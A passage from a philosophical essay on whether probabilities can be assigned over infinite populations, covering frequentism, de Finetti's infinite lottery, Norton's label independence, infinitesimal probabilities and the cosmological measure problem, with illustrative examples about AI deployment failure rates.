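Hájek replies that the law of large numbers presupposes the probability it is supposed to define. The law assumes independent trials with a chance p, and its conclusion holds only "with probability one". If probability is itself a limiting frequency, then "with probability one" must refer to a frequency in an endless series of endless series, and the convergence of that frequency is again guaranteed only with probability one. Hájek also thinks that exceptions are possible. A fair coin could land heads once and tails once, then heads twice and tails twice, then heads four times and tails four times, doubling each time, so that the share of heads would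 keep swinging between about 1/2 and 2/3. This series has probability 0, but so does any other particular series, including the ones that look well mixed.

Von Mises's definition avoids the circle by not using the law, but Hájek's other rebuttal applies to it, because the same trials could form collectives with different limits in two different orders. For example, a fair coin's tosses might begin, in time order, heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads, heads, tails. Another random series, from a coin with a 1/3 chance of heads, might begin tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, heads. We can reorder the fair coin's tosses to match the second series by taking the next unused head or tail each time, which gives tosses 2, 3, 1, 5, 8, 4 and so on. Every toss eventually gets a place because both series contain infinitely many heads and tails. The fair coin's tosses are then a collective with a limit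 of 1/2 in time order and 1/3 in the new order. If the new order happened to be their order in space, von Mises's conditions would give no reason to prefer either order.

We built the new order by looking at the outcomes, and the natural response is to object to it for that reason. But the frequentist has to explain what is wrong with doing so without mentioning chances, and "the order is independent of the outcomes" is ordinarily a claim about probabilities.

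Computability might avoid the problem, since Astor's definition of intrinsic density doesn't use probability. A frequentist could define the probability of heads as the limiting share of heads that is the same in every computable reordering of the tosses. But this only works once we have chosen a starting order. Heads have an intrinsic density of 1/2 in the time-ordered list and 1/3 in the reordered list, and each value is stable under computable reorderings of its own list. No computable reordering turns one list into the other, so both values fit the definition, and it gives no basis for choosing between the two starting orders.

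Steeger gives up the ambition that causes these problems. He drops von Mises's second condition and keeps only convergence. On his account, the probability of an attribute in a finite class is the limit in some endless series chosen to represent that class, provided the limit matches the actual frequency within a stated tolerance. Many series would do equally well, and the choice among them is a convention. The order of the series then can't mislead anyone, because the limit only describes a finite frequency, which doesn't depend on order. He regards the circularity as harmless because the law of large numbers shows that frequentism is self-consistent, even if it can't prove that frequencies converge.

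He also uses probability theory to calculate how large the class must be for a given tolerance. The typical gap between the frequency in N independent trials and the chance p is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a 1% failure rate, this is about 0.1 percentage points after 10,000 deployments and 0.01 percentage points after a million. These figures apply to any 10,000 or million deployments chosen without looking at their outcomes, so the law of large numbers is useful for finite classes of these sizes.

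This seems a good defence of how scientists use limiting frequencies, but it doesn't explain what makes one endless series a suitable representative of the class. Steeger is deliberately vague about this. For a coin, he mentions its symmetry, the physics of tossing and the record of past tosses. The probability then seems to come from these facts, and the endless series only expresses it in another form.

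Hájek makes a similar point with a dart player who gains confidence from a run of hits and improves with practice, so her throws are neither independent nor equally likely to hit. Steeger suggests imagining a long series of throws with her skill frozen at one moment. Hájek objects that her frozen skill is already a physical disposition to hit the target with a certain probability, so the frequency is an "idle wheel" that adds nothing. Steeger answers that frequencies still explain why probabilities obey Kolmogorov's axioms. Even if he is right, her skill, not the frequency, makes the order of the imagined throws irrelevant.

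Steeger mentions that Abrams reached much the same conclusion about infinite populations in genetics in 2006. Abrams argued that the ordering problem doesn't arise there because geneticists start with a notion of probability and derive the limit from it, letting only the size of the population grow without specifying its members.

We can decide where to list a coin toss before it lands, while heads still has some chance of coming up. Whole numbers are different because each one is already even or odd, so any ordering of them also orders the evens and odds. Possible AI goals are like whole numbers in this respect. Whether a goal is harmful depends on what the goal is, so anyone who lists the possible goals in some order also decides how the harmful ones are spaced. Chance would help only if some process selected a goal from the list, and that process would give each goal its own probability.

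## Can infinitely many possibilities be given equal probability?

The principle of indifference gives each of three doors a probability of 1/3. For the members of an endless list, no ordinary number works.

Philosophers usually discuss this as a lottery with one ticket for each positive whole number. Exactly one ticket wins, and no ticket is more likely to win than any other. De Finetti used this example in his case against countable additivity, and Bartha (2004) names it after him in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*.

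Suppose every ticket has the same probability ε of winning. If ε is positive, the combined probability of some finite set of tickets exceeds 1. For example, if ε is one in a billion, the first two billion tickets have a combined probability of 2. If ε is zero, countable additivity makes the probability that some ticket wins 0 + 0 + 0 + ..., which is 0. But some ticket is certain to win, so this probability should be 1.

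Countable additivity doesn't allow anything close to equality either. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, some finite set of tickets has at least 99% of the probability, and a larger finite set has at least 99.9999%. So a person who knows nothing about the draw must be almost certain that the winner is in a certain finite set, even though infinitely many tickets lie outside it. De Finetti thought it strange that a formal axiom should force anyone to hold such an opinion.

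One common reply is that nobody could hold such a lottery, because any real mechanism for picking a whole number would favour smaller numbers. Bartha answers that credences can be equal even when every possible mechanism is biased. If one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%, and you pick one without knowing which, your credence in heads should be 1/2. Similarly, for every mechanism that favours ticket 5 over ticket 9, there is another that does the opposite. He doesn't consider this decisive, since it assumes that we should treat the two mechanisms alike.

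### De Finetti's solution and its costs

De Finetti kept the equal probabilities and gave up countable additivity. Every ticket has probability 0, and so does every finite set of tickets, but the set of all tickets has probability 1. Finite additivity still holds, and the even-numbered and odd-numbered tickets can each have a total probability of 1/2. A probability of 0 no longer means that something is impossible, because one of these tickets will win. According to *Beyond finite additivity*, de Finetti rejected countable additivity only as a universal rule, and was happy to use it where it helped.

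We already accept something similar for points on a line. If a dart lands at a random point between 0 and 1, each point has probability 0, but the left half of the line has probability 1/2. This is consistent with countable additivity, which only lets us add probabilities over a list, because no list can include all the points in the left half. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014) argue by analogy in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* that when we move from an uncountable set to a countable one, we should also move from countable to finite additivity.

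However, giving every ticket a probability of 0 does not determine most other probabilities. A finitely additive assignment can give the even tickets a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.99 while still treating all individual tickets alike. As *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities* (2019) points out, "uniform" therefore has no obvious definition here, and statisticians have proposed several that are not equivalent.

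Lei and Kadane (2018), in *On the probability that two random integers are coprime*, compare three of these definitions by asking how likely two random whole numbers are to have no common factor other than 1. The textbook answer is 6/π², or about 60.8%, which is the limit, as n grows, of the share of such pairs when both numbers range from 1 to n.

| What "uniform" requires | Probability of no common factor |
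|---|---|
| Every set with a limiting frequency has that frequency as its probability | 60.8% |
| Moving every member of a set up by one leaves its probability unchanged | anything from 0 to 60.8% |
| For every k, the numbers that leave a given remainder when divided by k have probability 1/k | anything from 0 to 60.8% |

Even the strictest of these definitions, the one based on frequencies, does not determine a single probability for a set that has no density. One such set consists of tickets 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31, 64 to 127 and so on. Its running share of the tickets is about 2/3 at the end of each block and falls to 1/3 before the next block starts, so the share has no limit. Assignments that respect all limiting frequencies can give this set any probability from 1/3 to 2/3.

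Kerkvliet and Meester narrow the range by adding a condition about fractions of fractions. If we keep every third even number, for instance, the resulting set should have probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. With this condition and two technical ones, many sets without a density get a unique value, which we can find by giving each number n a weight of 1/n when we count. The stretches 1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on, each twice as long as the one before, then have roughly equal weight. The set in the earlier example contains every other stretch, so its probability is 1/2. Some sets still have no unique value, and the method assumes the usual order of the numbers.

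De Finetti's solution also seems to allow a sure loss. Suppose Ann thinks that each ticket has probability 0. She should then consider it fair to promise, for nothing in return, to pay a dollar if ticket 1 wins, and likewise for ticket 2, ticket 3 and so on. If she makes all of these promises, she will lose a dollar whichever ticket wins. But the argument assumes that bets that are fair one at a time are also fair together. *Beyond finite additivity* explains that de Finetti knew this was not strictly true, because people dislike risk. He accepted it as an approximation for the other axioms, where the argument needs at most three small bets. Ann is sure to lose only if she makes infinitely many bets, so she can reasonably refuse to make them all.

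Two independent lotteries of this kind produce a stranger result. Suppose Ann reads only the first winning number, which is 4,000,012. Only 4,000,012 tickets in the second lottery have that number or a lower one, and any finite set of tickets has probability 0, so she gives probability 1 to the second winning number being higher. She would do the same whatever number she read. By the same reasoning, Bob, who reads only the second number, gives probability 1 to the first being higher.

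In standard probability theory, someone's credence before looking is a weighted average of the credences she might have afterwards. Ann should then have been certain before the draw that the second number would be higher and, by Bob's reasoning, also certain that the first would be. Lei and Kadane note that the averaging rule can fail when probabilities are only finitely additive, so there is no formal contradiction. We also can't work out what she should have believed by counting pairs. If both numbers range up to n, the second is higher in about half of the pairs, but if the second ranges up to 100n, it is higher in about 99.5% of them.

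*Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) defends de Finetti's reasons for dropping countable additivity but admits that doing so has counter-intuitive consequences, one of which looks like a paradox. It proposes to avoid the paradox by rejecting conditionalisation, the rule that when we learn something, our new credences should equal our earlier credences conditional on it. That would be a serious loss, because the engineer relied on this rule when she saw a deployment fail and raised her credence in the higher failure rate from 1/2 to 5/6.

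### Norton's proof

Norton (2021), in *Infinite Lottery Machines*, thinks de Finetti didn't give up enough. He asks what it means to choose a ticket "without favour", so as not to presuppose that the lottery has probabilities. A well-made roulette wheel would be just as fair if we rearranged its numbers in any way. Norton generalizes this into a condition called label independence, under which every truth about the chances of the outcomes stays true however we permute their labels. He doesn't assume that these chances are probabilities.

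On an endless set of tickets, this condition rules out even finite additivity. The proof has four steps:

1. Swap labels 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. The odd tickets now have the even labels and vice versa. By label independence, the odd tickets as a group have the same chance as the even ones.
2. Divide the tickets into four classes, each containing every fourth number. Class A is 1, 5, 9, ..., class B is 2, 6, 10, ..., class C is 3, 7, 11, ..., and class D is 4, 8, 12, .... Similar swaps show that all four classes have the same chance.
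3. Go back to the original labels and rearrange them as follows. Put the odd labels 1, 3, 5, 7, ... on the tickets in class A, in order, and put the even labels 2, 4, 6, 8, ... on all the other tickets, in order. Every ticket still has exactly one label.
4. Step 1 applies to any labelling, so the tickets with odd labels again have the same chance as those with even labels. This means that class A has the same chance as classes B, C and D together.

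If these chances were probabilities, the four equal classes would have 1/4 each, and B, C and D together would have 3/4. But by step 4, A has the same chance as B, C and D together, so 1/4 would have to equal 3/4.

The proof never adds up an infinite list of probabilities, so it still works without countable additivity. But it needs infinitely many tickets. In a lottery with 100 tickets, step 3 would fail because there would be 50 odd-numbered labels to put on only 25 tickets in class A.

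Comparing likelihoods instead of assigning numbers doesn't avoid the problem either, if we want the comparisons to behave in the usual way. Pruss (2020), in *Label independence and lotteries*, makes only three assumptions. The first is that simple relabellings preserve likelihood. The second is that either the even tickets or the odd ones are more likely to win than the empty set. The third is that combining two separate sets, each more likely than the empty set, gives a set more likely than at least one of them. The even tickets consist of the multiples of 4 and the remaining even numbers. By relabelling, both parts are as likely as the whole. But the third assumption implies that the whole is more likely than at least one of its parts, which is a contradiction.

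### What survives every relabelling

In a later post, *Probability for truly fair infinite lotteries*, Pruss (2022) works out which probabilities are left if we insist on label independence. He considers finitely additive assignments of ordinary real numbers that may leave some sets without a probability. Apart from the trivial assignment, which covers only the empty set and the set of all tickets, exactly one assignment is unchanged by every permutation of the tickets. It gives probability 0 to every finite set and probability 1 to every set that leaves out only finitely many tickets. All other sets have no probability. Pruss credits this assignment to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen.

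A permutation can turn any infinite set with an infinite complement into any other such set. So either all such sets have the same probability or none has a probability. Suppose they all have probability p. The even numbers consist of the multiples of 4 and the rest, which are both such sets, so p = p + p and p must be 0. The odd numbers then also have probability 0, so the probability that some ticket wins is 0 + 0 = 0 instead of 1. Therefore none of these sets has a probability.

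If one nonempty finite set of tickets has a probability, so does every other set of the same size. Two such sets can overlap in exactly one ticket, so single tickets have probabilities too. All tickets must have the same probability, which can only be 0. Every finite set then has probability 0, and every set that leaves out finitely many tickets has probability 1.

These are the same cases that reordering did not affect, namely endless lists with only finitely many failures or only finitely many successes. In both settings, a permutation can turn any infinite set with an infinite complement into any other, so no value between 0 and 1 holds under every reordering. Van Inwagen's assignment therefore makes it certain that the winning number is above a trillion but gives no probability that it is even.

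### Infinitesimal probabilities

Other philosophers and mathematicians want to replace the zeros with infinitesimals. A positive infinitesimal is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Abraham Robinson gave such numbers a rigorous foundation in the 1960s. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2011) starts from the intuition that the probability of any set of tickets is the sum of the probabilities of its members. Real numbers don't allow this for a fair endless lottery, so the paper uses a larger number system that contains infinitesimals.

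*Fair Infinite Lotteries* (Wenmackers and Horsten, 2010) shows how to construct the probabilities. To measure a set, we count how many of its members are among the first ticket, the first two tickets, the first three and so on. For the set of all tickets, the counts are 1, 2, 3, 4, .... For the even tickets, they are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, .... Wenmackers and Horsten treat each endless sequence of counts as a single number instead of looking for its limit. They call the number 1, 2, 3, 4, ... α, and it is larger than every whole number because the sequence eventually passes each one.

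For the set that contains only ticket 7, the counts are six zeros followed by endless ones. This sequence differs from 1, 1, 1, ... in only six places, so it equals the ordinary number 1. Ticket 7 therefore has probability 1/α, as does every other ticket. A set of k tickets has probability k/α, and all the tickets together have α/α = 1.

This restores several things that de Finetti gave up. Every ticket has a positive probability of winning, and holding two tickets is better than holding one. The probability of a set is again a kind of sum of its members' probabilities, but the sum runs over the extended number system, so ordinary countable additivity doesn't return. Rounding each probability to the nearest real number makes every ticket's probability 0 again. Wenmackers and Horsten describe de Finetti's missing total as an accumulation of rounding errors, since rounding removes only 1/α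 from each ticket's probability, but α such errors add up to 1.

The method still depends on the labels, because "the first n tickets" means the n tickets with the lowest numbers. If we reorder the tickets so that only every fourth one is even, the probability of an even ticket falls from about 1/2 to about 1/4. Wenmackers and Horsten list four intuitions about fair lotteries: all tickets have equal probability, every set of tickets has a probability, a set's probability is the sum of its tickets' probabilities, and labels don't matter. They keep the first three, in adjusted form, and give up the fourth.

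The method also involves an arbitrary choice, which affects whether the even tickets make up exactly half of the total. When n is even, exactly half of the first n tickets are even, but when n is odd, slightly fewer than half are. Wenmackers and Horsten use a "free ultrafilter" to decide which values of n matter. For each set of values, it picks either that set or its complement as decisive. It never picks a finite set, and its choices are consistent with each other. If the even values are decisive, the even tickets have a probability of exactly 1/2. If the odd values are decisive, the probability is 1/2 − 1/(2α), as though starting the numbering at 1 gave the odd tickets an advantage.

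Wenmackers and Horsten see no reason to prefer one ultrafilter to another, and say that the choice makes only infinitesimal differences. That is true for sets that have a density, such as the even numbers, but not for all sets. For example, as n grows, the share of the first n tickets that are numbered 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. The ultrafilter determines which values of n count, so one ultrafilter can give this set a probability close to 2/3 and another a probability close to 1/3, with the tickets in the same order.

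No one can write down such an ultrafilter, either. Mathematicians prove that one exists using a form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist but gives no way to construct them. Wenmackers and Horsten reply that de Finetti's solution is no better in this respect if it is to cover all sets of tickets, and Kerkvliet and Meester confirm that it then also needs a form of the axiom.

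Pruss objects more generally that infinitesimal probabilities are underdetermined, meaning that we have no rational basis for choosing one infinitesimal over another. In a simple example from his 2022 post, we require label independence but allow infinitesimals. We can then pick any positive infinitesimal ε, assign nε to every set of n tickets, and assign 1 − nε to every set that leaves out n tickets. Using 2ε instead of ε would work equally well. These are the only new assignments that infinitesimals allow, so the even tickets still have no probability.

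*Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) calls the charge of underdetermination baseless. A companion paper, *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020), argues that the charge fails for "hyperfinite" models. These have an infinite number of outcomes, H, but obey the same rules as finite models, so each of H equally likely tickets has a probability of exactly 1/H. Choosing H therefore fixes the infinitesimal. But Wenmackers and Horsten had already pointed out that a hyperfinite lottery includes tickets with infinite numbers, so it is a different problem from the lottery over 1, 2, 3 and so on.

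### Norton's alternative to probability

Norton keeps label independence and gives up additivity. If a permutation can turn one set of tickets into another, the two sets have the same chance, so a set's chance depends only on how many tickets it contains and how many it leaves out. The result is a scale with a single value for everything in the middle:

| The winning ticket is in | Example | How Norton interprets the chance |
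|---|---|---|
| a finite set | tickets 1 to 1,000,000 | we should not expect it |
| an infinite set with an infinite complement | the even tickets, or the multiples of 100 | as likely as not |
| a set that leaves out finitely many tickets | every ticket above 1,000,000 | we should expect it |

The multiples of 4 are "as likely as not", and so are the other even numbers and all the even numbers together. Adding the chances of two separate outcomes therefore doesn't give the chance that one of them occurs, so "as likely as not" doesn't mean a probability of 1/2.

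Label independence also doesn't determine whether two tickets have a better chance of winning than one. Norton thinks that physical facts about a particular lottery can settle this. In the steady-state theory of the universe, for example, the chance that a hydrogen atom appears in a region is proportional to the region's volume, so two cubic metres have twice the chance of one. In a lottery with this feature, ordinary probabilities apply to finite sets. If we know that the winner is one of tickets 1 to 10, each has probability 1/10. Norton notes that this reverses de Finetti's solution, in which addition is useful for infinite sets but trivial for finite ones.

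Norton argues that we couldn't discover hidden probabilities by repeating the lottery many times and watching how often an even number comes up. Some permutation maps the even numbers onto the multiples of 1,000. Applying it to each of 100 independent lotteries turns the outcome "exactly 50 even numbers" into "exactly 50 multiples of 1,000", so these outcomes have the same chance. The same is true for any count other than 50. If we should expect about half of the draws to be even, we should also expect about half to be multiples of 1,000, and no probability distribution allows that for every class that the even numbers can be mapped onto.

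In an earlier version of the argument, Norton claimed that every possible count of even numbers in 100 draws has the same chance. He has retracted this because no relabelling turns "no even numbers" into "exactly 50 even numbers". We therefore often can't use his calculus to compare the chances of different frequencies. This makes it much weaker than probability theory, and Norton accepts that weakness as a consequence of knowing only that the lottery is fair.

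Norton also considers whether anyone could build such a lottery. If the machine uses ordinary random devices such as coins or spinning pointers, each possible winning number must have the same probability, which can only be 0. The probabilities for these devices are countably additive, so the probability that the machine produces any number at all is also 0. The only exceptions are designs whose outcomes have no defined probability, and as far as we know nobody could read the result of one. Norton suggests a quantum design instead, in which a particle with an exactly definite momentum is spread evenly over infinite space and we measure which of infinitely many equal intervals it is in. But he mainly regards the lottery as an idealisation, like a perfectly fair coin.

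### Does fairness require label independence?

Norton's main argument is that choosing without favour means label independence, while nothing about the lottery requires chances to add up. Someone who gives the even-numbered tickets a probability of 1/2 has to prefer some numberings of the tickets to others. Norton thinks they have then replaced the original lottery with one they find easier to handle.

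Bartha, who discusses an earlier form of Norton's proof, draws the opposite conclusion. He points out that label independence also fails for the dart that lands between 0 and 1. We can relabel the points by squeezing the left half of the line into the first quarter and stretching the right half over the rest. If labels didn't matter, the left half and the first quarter would have the same probability, but nobody abandons the uniform distribution because it gives them different probabilities. Bartha concludes that a relabelling is acceptable only if it preserves whatever matters to the probabilities, which in this case includes the distances between points.

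For the lottery, he allows two kinds of relabelling: shifting all the numbers by a fixed amount, and rearranging finitely many tickets. He proves that these never lead to a contradiction. Shifting the numbers by one turns odd into even, so an odd draw and an even draw can each have probability 1/2. Norton's proof also requires a relabelling that turns the odd tickets into every fourth ticket, and no allowed relabelling does this.

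Bartha also avoids de Finetti's zeros, by comparing individual tickets through bets rather than giving them probabilities. If Ann thinks it fair to receive a dollar if ticket 5 wins and pay a dollar if ticket 9 wins, with no money changing hands otherwise, she treats the two tickets as equally likely without putting a number on either. This doesn't violate countable additivity, because there are no ticket probabilities to add up.

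When a reader raised a similar point about the real numbers, Pruss answered that a "uniform" choice of a point is not really a fair lottery, because the structure of the line affects the choice. This seems right, and it shows that Bartha's comparison applies when the arrangement of the tickets is physical. Distances on a dartboard are physical, and the dart's behaviour depends on them. Tickets that are equal intervals of space in which a particle might appear also have a physical arrangement. But if the ticket numbers are only names, there are no distances between tickets to preserve.

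However, Norton's condition is stronger than what most people mean by a fair lottery, which is that every ticket is as good as every other. The two are equivalent in a finite lottery, because we can produce any permutation by swapping tickets two at a time. But in an infinite lottery, a permutation can move infinitely many tickets, which no finite series of swaps can do. So Ann could consistently hold that all tickets are equally good but that the even-numbered tickets together are better than the multiples of 4.

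This weaker kind of fairness doesn't give the even tickets a probability of 1/2, though. De Finetti gives every single ticket the same probability, zero, which allows the even tickets together to have any probability from 0 to 1. If we require label independence instead, no probability for the even tickets is possible. To get 1/2, we have to add something about how the tickets are arranged.

In Norton and Parker (2021), *An Infinite Lottery Paradox*, Matthew Parker proposes a compromise that keeps label independence but gives up the assumption that we can compare every pair of sets. Suppose someone offers you a bet on the even tickets and a bet on the multiples of 4, at the same price and with the same prize. You should prefer the bet on the even tickets, because it wins whenever the other does and sometimes when it doesn't. Norton assigns both bets the same chance, so his chances give no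 reason for this preference. Parker therefore counts a set as more likely than any part of it. This doesn't contradict Pruss's proposition, because Parker only compares sets and never gives them numbers.

Norton replies that ordinary probability theory also doesn't always make a set more likely than its parts. A dart has probability 0 of hitting one given point and also of hitting any of a million given points. But Parker's advice about the bets is correct whatever we think about chances. His relation also ranks the even tickets above any finite set and below any set that leaves out only finitely many tickets. Its weakness is that it cannot compare two infinite sets with no members in common. For example, it doesn't make the even tickets more likely than the odd ones, less likely, or equally likely.

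Wenmackers and Horsten say they would give up label independence, uncomfortably, rather than the laws of probability. Bartha likewise says that a probability over an infinite population depends on how we arrange its members as well as on who they are. Both positions are consistent, but anyone who accepts either and gives the even-numbered tickets a combined 50% chance of winning has to explain why the usual order of the numbers is the right one.

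## Is any counting order the right one, and what follows if none is?

If the probability of an even-numbered ticket depends on how one arranges the tickets, the question of what that probability is may be incomplete. The physicist Edwin Jaynes, a leading objective Bayesian, held this view. Objective Bayesians think that a person's information determines which credences are rational. In a 2003 passage that Norton quotes in *Infinite Lottery Machines*, Jaynes calls paradoxes about infinite sets a "morbid infection" in probability theory. He blames people who jump straight to an infinite set and then ask questions whose answers depend on how one approaches it.

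### Jaynes's rule and Norton's reply

Jaynes's rule is to calculate the probability on a finite set, then let the set grow in a stated way. Until we specify how it grows, the infinite set has no probabilities, so "What is the probability that a whole number is even?" has no answer by itself. If we draw from the numbers 1 to N with equal probabilities and let N grow, the answer is 1/2. If we draw the same way from the first N entries of a list in which only every fourth number is even, it is 1/4. For Jaynes, these are correct answers to two different questions.

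The rule works well when the infinite set stands in for a large finite one. An engineer who lets the number of sessions go to infinity to simplify a formula already knows which sessions she means. Steeger defends using limits in this kind of way.

Norton objects that Jaynes has no good reason to exclude infinite sets without a preferred order, because some might be real. He also repeats that anyone who adds an order replaces the fair lottery with a different one.

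Jaynes could accept this and say that such a lottery has no probabilities. That would be a minor concession if every infinite population in science had a natural way of growing, but his rule gives no probabilities for any real population that lacks one.

### Time, space and production

Ordering by time, the obvious choice for deployments, doesn't work for every infinite population. If space is endless, infinitely many civilisations may build AI in the same year, and a list by date would never get past that year. According to relativity, observers who move relative to each other can also disagree about which of two distant events came first. And an order in time can conflict with an equally natural order in space, as in the example of the coin on the train.

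The order of production has a similar weakness. A developer can number its own models, but if two developers work in separate galaxies, nothing about production determines how to merge their lists. Suppose 1% of one developer's deployments fail and 5% of the other's. Taking one deployment from each in turn gives a failure rate of 3%. Taking ten from the first for every one from the second gives about 1.4%.

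For populations spread through space, we can count inside a region and let the region grow. A growing cube and a growing ball with a different centre will give the same share of surviving civilisations if two conditions hold.

First, the statistics must be uniform, meaning that if we divide space into large enough blocks, every block contains about the same number of civilisations and about the same share p of survivors. Second, the region's edge must contain a negligible share of the cases. The blocks entirely inside the region then give a share close to p, and only the partial blocks at the edge could move the overall share away from p. The outermost layer has about 0.6% of the blocks in a cube 1,000 blocks wide, and about 0.06% in a cube 10,000 blocks wide. The edge matters less as the region grows, so the region's shape and centre make no difference in the limit.

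If the statistics aren't uniform, growing regions of different shapes can give different frequencies, even when their edges are negligible. Suppose that all civilisations east of some plane survive and all those west of it perish. The survival rate is then 1/2 in a cube centred on the plane and 2/3 in a box that extends twice as far east of it as west, however large the cube and the box grow.

Rapid growth breaks the second condition. In a count by date, the newest cases form the edge. If the population doubles every year, half of all the cases so far are less than a year old, no matter how long the count runs.

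Suppose the number of new deployments doubles every year, and 1% of them fail and end at once, while the rest succeed and end a year later. In a list by start date, the failure rate is 1%. A list by end date includes all the failures so far but only about half of the successes, so its failure rate is about 2%. With doubling, a fixed one-year delay is enough to make the two orders disagree, but when a developer started 100 deployments a day, they could disagree only if deployments lasted longer and longer without limit.

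### The measure problem in cosmology

*Eternal inflation* (Norton, 2018) presents cosmology as a case where a real scientific theory leads to an infinite population with no preferred order.

Inflation is a hypothetical period of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe. Alan Guth proposed it in 1981 to explain why space is so nearly flat and why matter is spread so evenly. A field called the inflaton drives the expansion while its energy is high. The energy falls slowly, and inflation stops when it nears its minimum. But quantum fluctuations raise the energy in some places and lower it in others. Where they raise it, space expands faster, so those places soon make up most of the volume. Inflation then continues forever in most of space and ends only in pockets, each of which becomes a universe of ordinary matter. There are infinitely many of these pocket universes, and their properties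 can differ.

Physicists want to know whether the theory makes a universe like ours likely. Many of them treat our civilisation as a random pick from all civilisations, an approach Alexander Vilenkin calls the principle of mediocrity. The probability of observing some property would then be the share of observers who find it. But infinitely many observers find it and infinitely many don't, so this share is infinity divided by infinity.

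The usual remedy is a cutoff. Physicists count the observers in a finite part of spacetime, calculate the share with a given property, and let that part grow until it includes everything. Jaynes recommended this approach, but different cutoffs give different results.

One type of cutoff counts everything in a volume of space up to some time, then moves that time later. To apply it, we have to decide which distant events count as simultaneous. There are many ways to do this, they lead to different probabilities, and none is naturally preferred.

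Counting up to a time also leads to what Guth calls the youngness problem. During inflation, space expands about 2.7-fold in each direction in one "Hubble time" (a tiny fraction of a second), so its volume grows about 20-fold. If new pocket universes form in proportion to that volume, about 95% of those formed so far are less than one Hubble time old. For every universe of a given age, there are about 20 that are one Hubble time younger and about ten trillion that are ten Hubble times younger. With this cutoff, we should therefore be almost certain to live in a universe barely old enough to have observers, and it would be a remarkable accident that ours is as old as it is.

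Another type of cutoff counts only the observers near a single path through spacetime, so it doesn't give extra weight to the new volume elsewhere. However, its results depend on the conditions where the path starts, and Sergei Winitzki prefers volume cutoffs because they avoid this dependence.

Norton explains the difference with an endless array of fair coins, one of which is ours. To find the share of coins that show heads, we have to choose an order. But if we know that our own coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, we don't need to count the others. A cutoff that follows one path treats a universe like our own coin, but the chances then depend on where the path began, which nobody knows.

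### Is there a correct cutoff?

Guth listed the whole numbers in a repeating pattern of two odd numbers and then one even number, so that 2/3 of them seem to be odd. He concluded that a probability on an infinite set requires a method of truncating the set. He thinks physicists need to find one because in eternal inflation "anything that can happen will happen" infinitely often, so they can't predict anything just from knowing what is possible.

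Max Tegmark gave an optimistic defence of this search in 2005. He noted that statistical mechanics and quantum physics also had trouble calculating probabilities at first, and that both became testable theories. He suggested that inflation might similarly end up with a unique method. Guth, David Kaiser and Yasunori Nomura have likewise argued that the lack of an agreed cutoff is no worse than other problems that physical theories have faced.

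This defence has some force, because physicists can treat a cutoff as part of their hypothesis and reject it if it makes bad predictions, as they can with a cutoff that leads to the youngness problem. But in statistical mechanics they could check the calculated probabilities against frequencies in repeated experiments, whereas we observe only one pocket universe. Several cutoffs might make our observations likely while giving different probabilities for everything else.

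Paul Steinhardt draws the opposite conclusion. He says we can sort an infinite sack of quarters and pennies to suggest many different proportions, and no way of sorting is correct, so we can't determine which coin is more likely. Steinhardt, Anna Ijjas and Abraham Loeb argue that a theory with this problem makes no testable predictions.

Norton thinks both sides wrongly assume that we can't reason about a theory's outcomes at all if the theory doesn't give them probabilities. He holds that we may use probabilities only where facts about a system support them, as the physics of coin tossing does for coins. He quotes the physicists Stefan Hollands and Robert Wald, who compare some arguments about the early universe to imagining a blindfolded Creator throwing a dart at a board of initial conditions, a throw for which nobody has evidence.

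Norton then applies label independence to the pocket universes and gets the same scale of chances as for the infinite lottery. Cosmologists describe the density of a universe by a number, Ω, which is very close to 1 in ours. Suppose Ω is between 0.9 and 1.1 in infinitely many universes, between 0.8 and 1.2 but outside the narrower range in infinitely many others, and outside both ranges in infinitely many more. Norton gives the two ranges the same chance, "as likely as not", although every universe in the narrower range is also in the wider one. He can still say that a property found in only finitely many universes is less likely than either. But he admits that his logic confirms the predictive problems of eternal inflation, since almost every property a cosmologist might want to test gets the same chance.

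His diagnosis of the debate seems right, but his solution discards more than it needs to. He derives label independence from mediocrity, but as with the lottery tickets, one can be indifferent between single universes without being indifferent between infinite sets of them. Pocket universes have locations in spacetime as well as names. Some form near each other or inside the same inflating region, and a physicist can reasonably reject orders that scramble these relations. These facts rule out many contrived orders but don't select a single one, since volume and path cutoffs both respect the structure of spacetime and still give different probabilities.

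### Generations of models that keep doubling

Even when everyone accepts one order, the running share may have no limit. Suppose a developer releases one generation of models after another, and each generation has twice as many deployments as the last. In the first, third, fifth and every later odd-numbered generation, a flaw makes all the deployments fail. The developer fixes it each time, so the even-numbered generations are safe, but the next redesign brings it back. Counted by date, the failures look like this:

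| After generation | Deployments so far | Failures so far | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 71.4% |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 31 | 21 | 67.7% |
| 6 | 63 | 21 | 33.3% |
| 7 | 127 | 85 | 66.9% |
| 8 | 255 | 85 | 33.3% |

After m failing generations, there have been 1 + 4 + 16 + ... + 4^(m−1) = (4^m − 1)/3 failures. If the last generation failed, there have been 4^m/2 − 1 deployments, so the share of failures approaches 2/3 as m grows. The next, safe generation raises the number of deployments to 4^m − 1, which makes the share exactly 1/3. The running share swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and each swing takes twice as many deployments as the one before.

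The frequency of failure has no limit here, even though the order by date is natural and everyone knows what happens in each generation. The fifth of Hájek's fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism is that limits can fail to exist in this way, which leaves the frequentist without a probability. Counting generations instead of deployments gives a failure rate of one half, but a customer wants to know about deployments, almost all of which belong to the last few generations.

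The example still works if only some deployments in a bad generation fail. Suppose each deployment fails independently, with a chance of 5% in odd-numbered generations and 1% in even-numbered ones. With probability 1, the running share of failures swings forever between about 2.3% and 3.7%. The share within each large generation is predictable, but the running share keeps swinging because the chance of failure changes from one generation to the next.

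### Upper and lower probabilities

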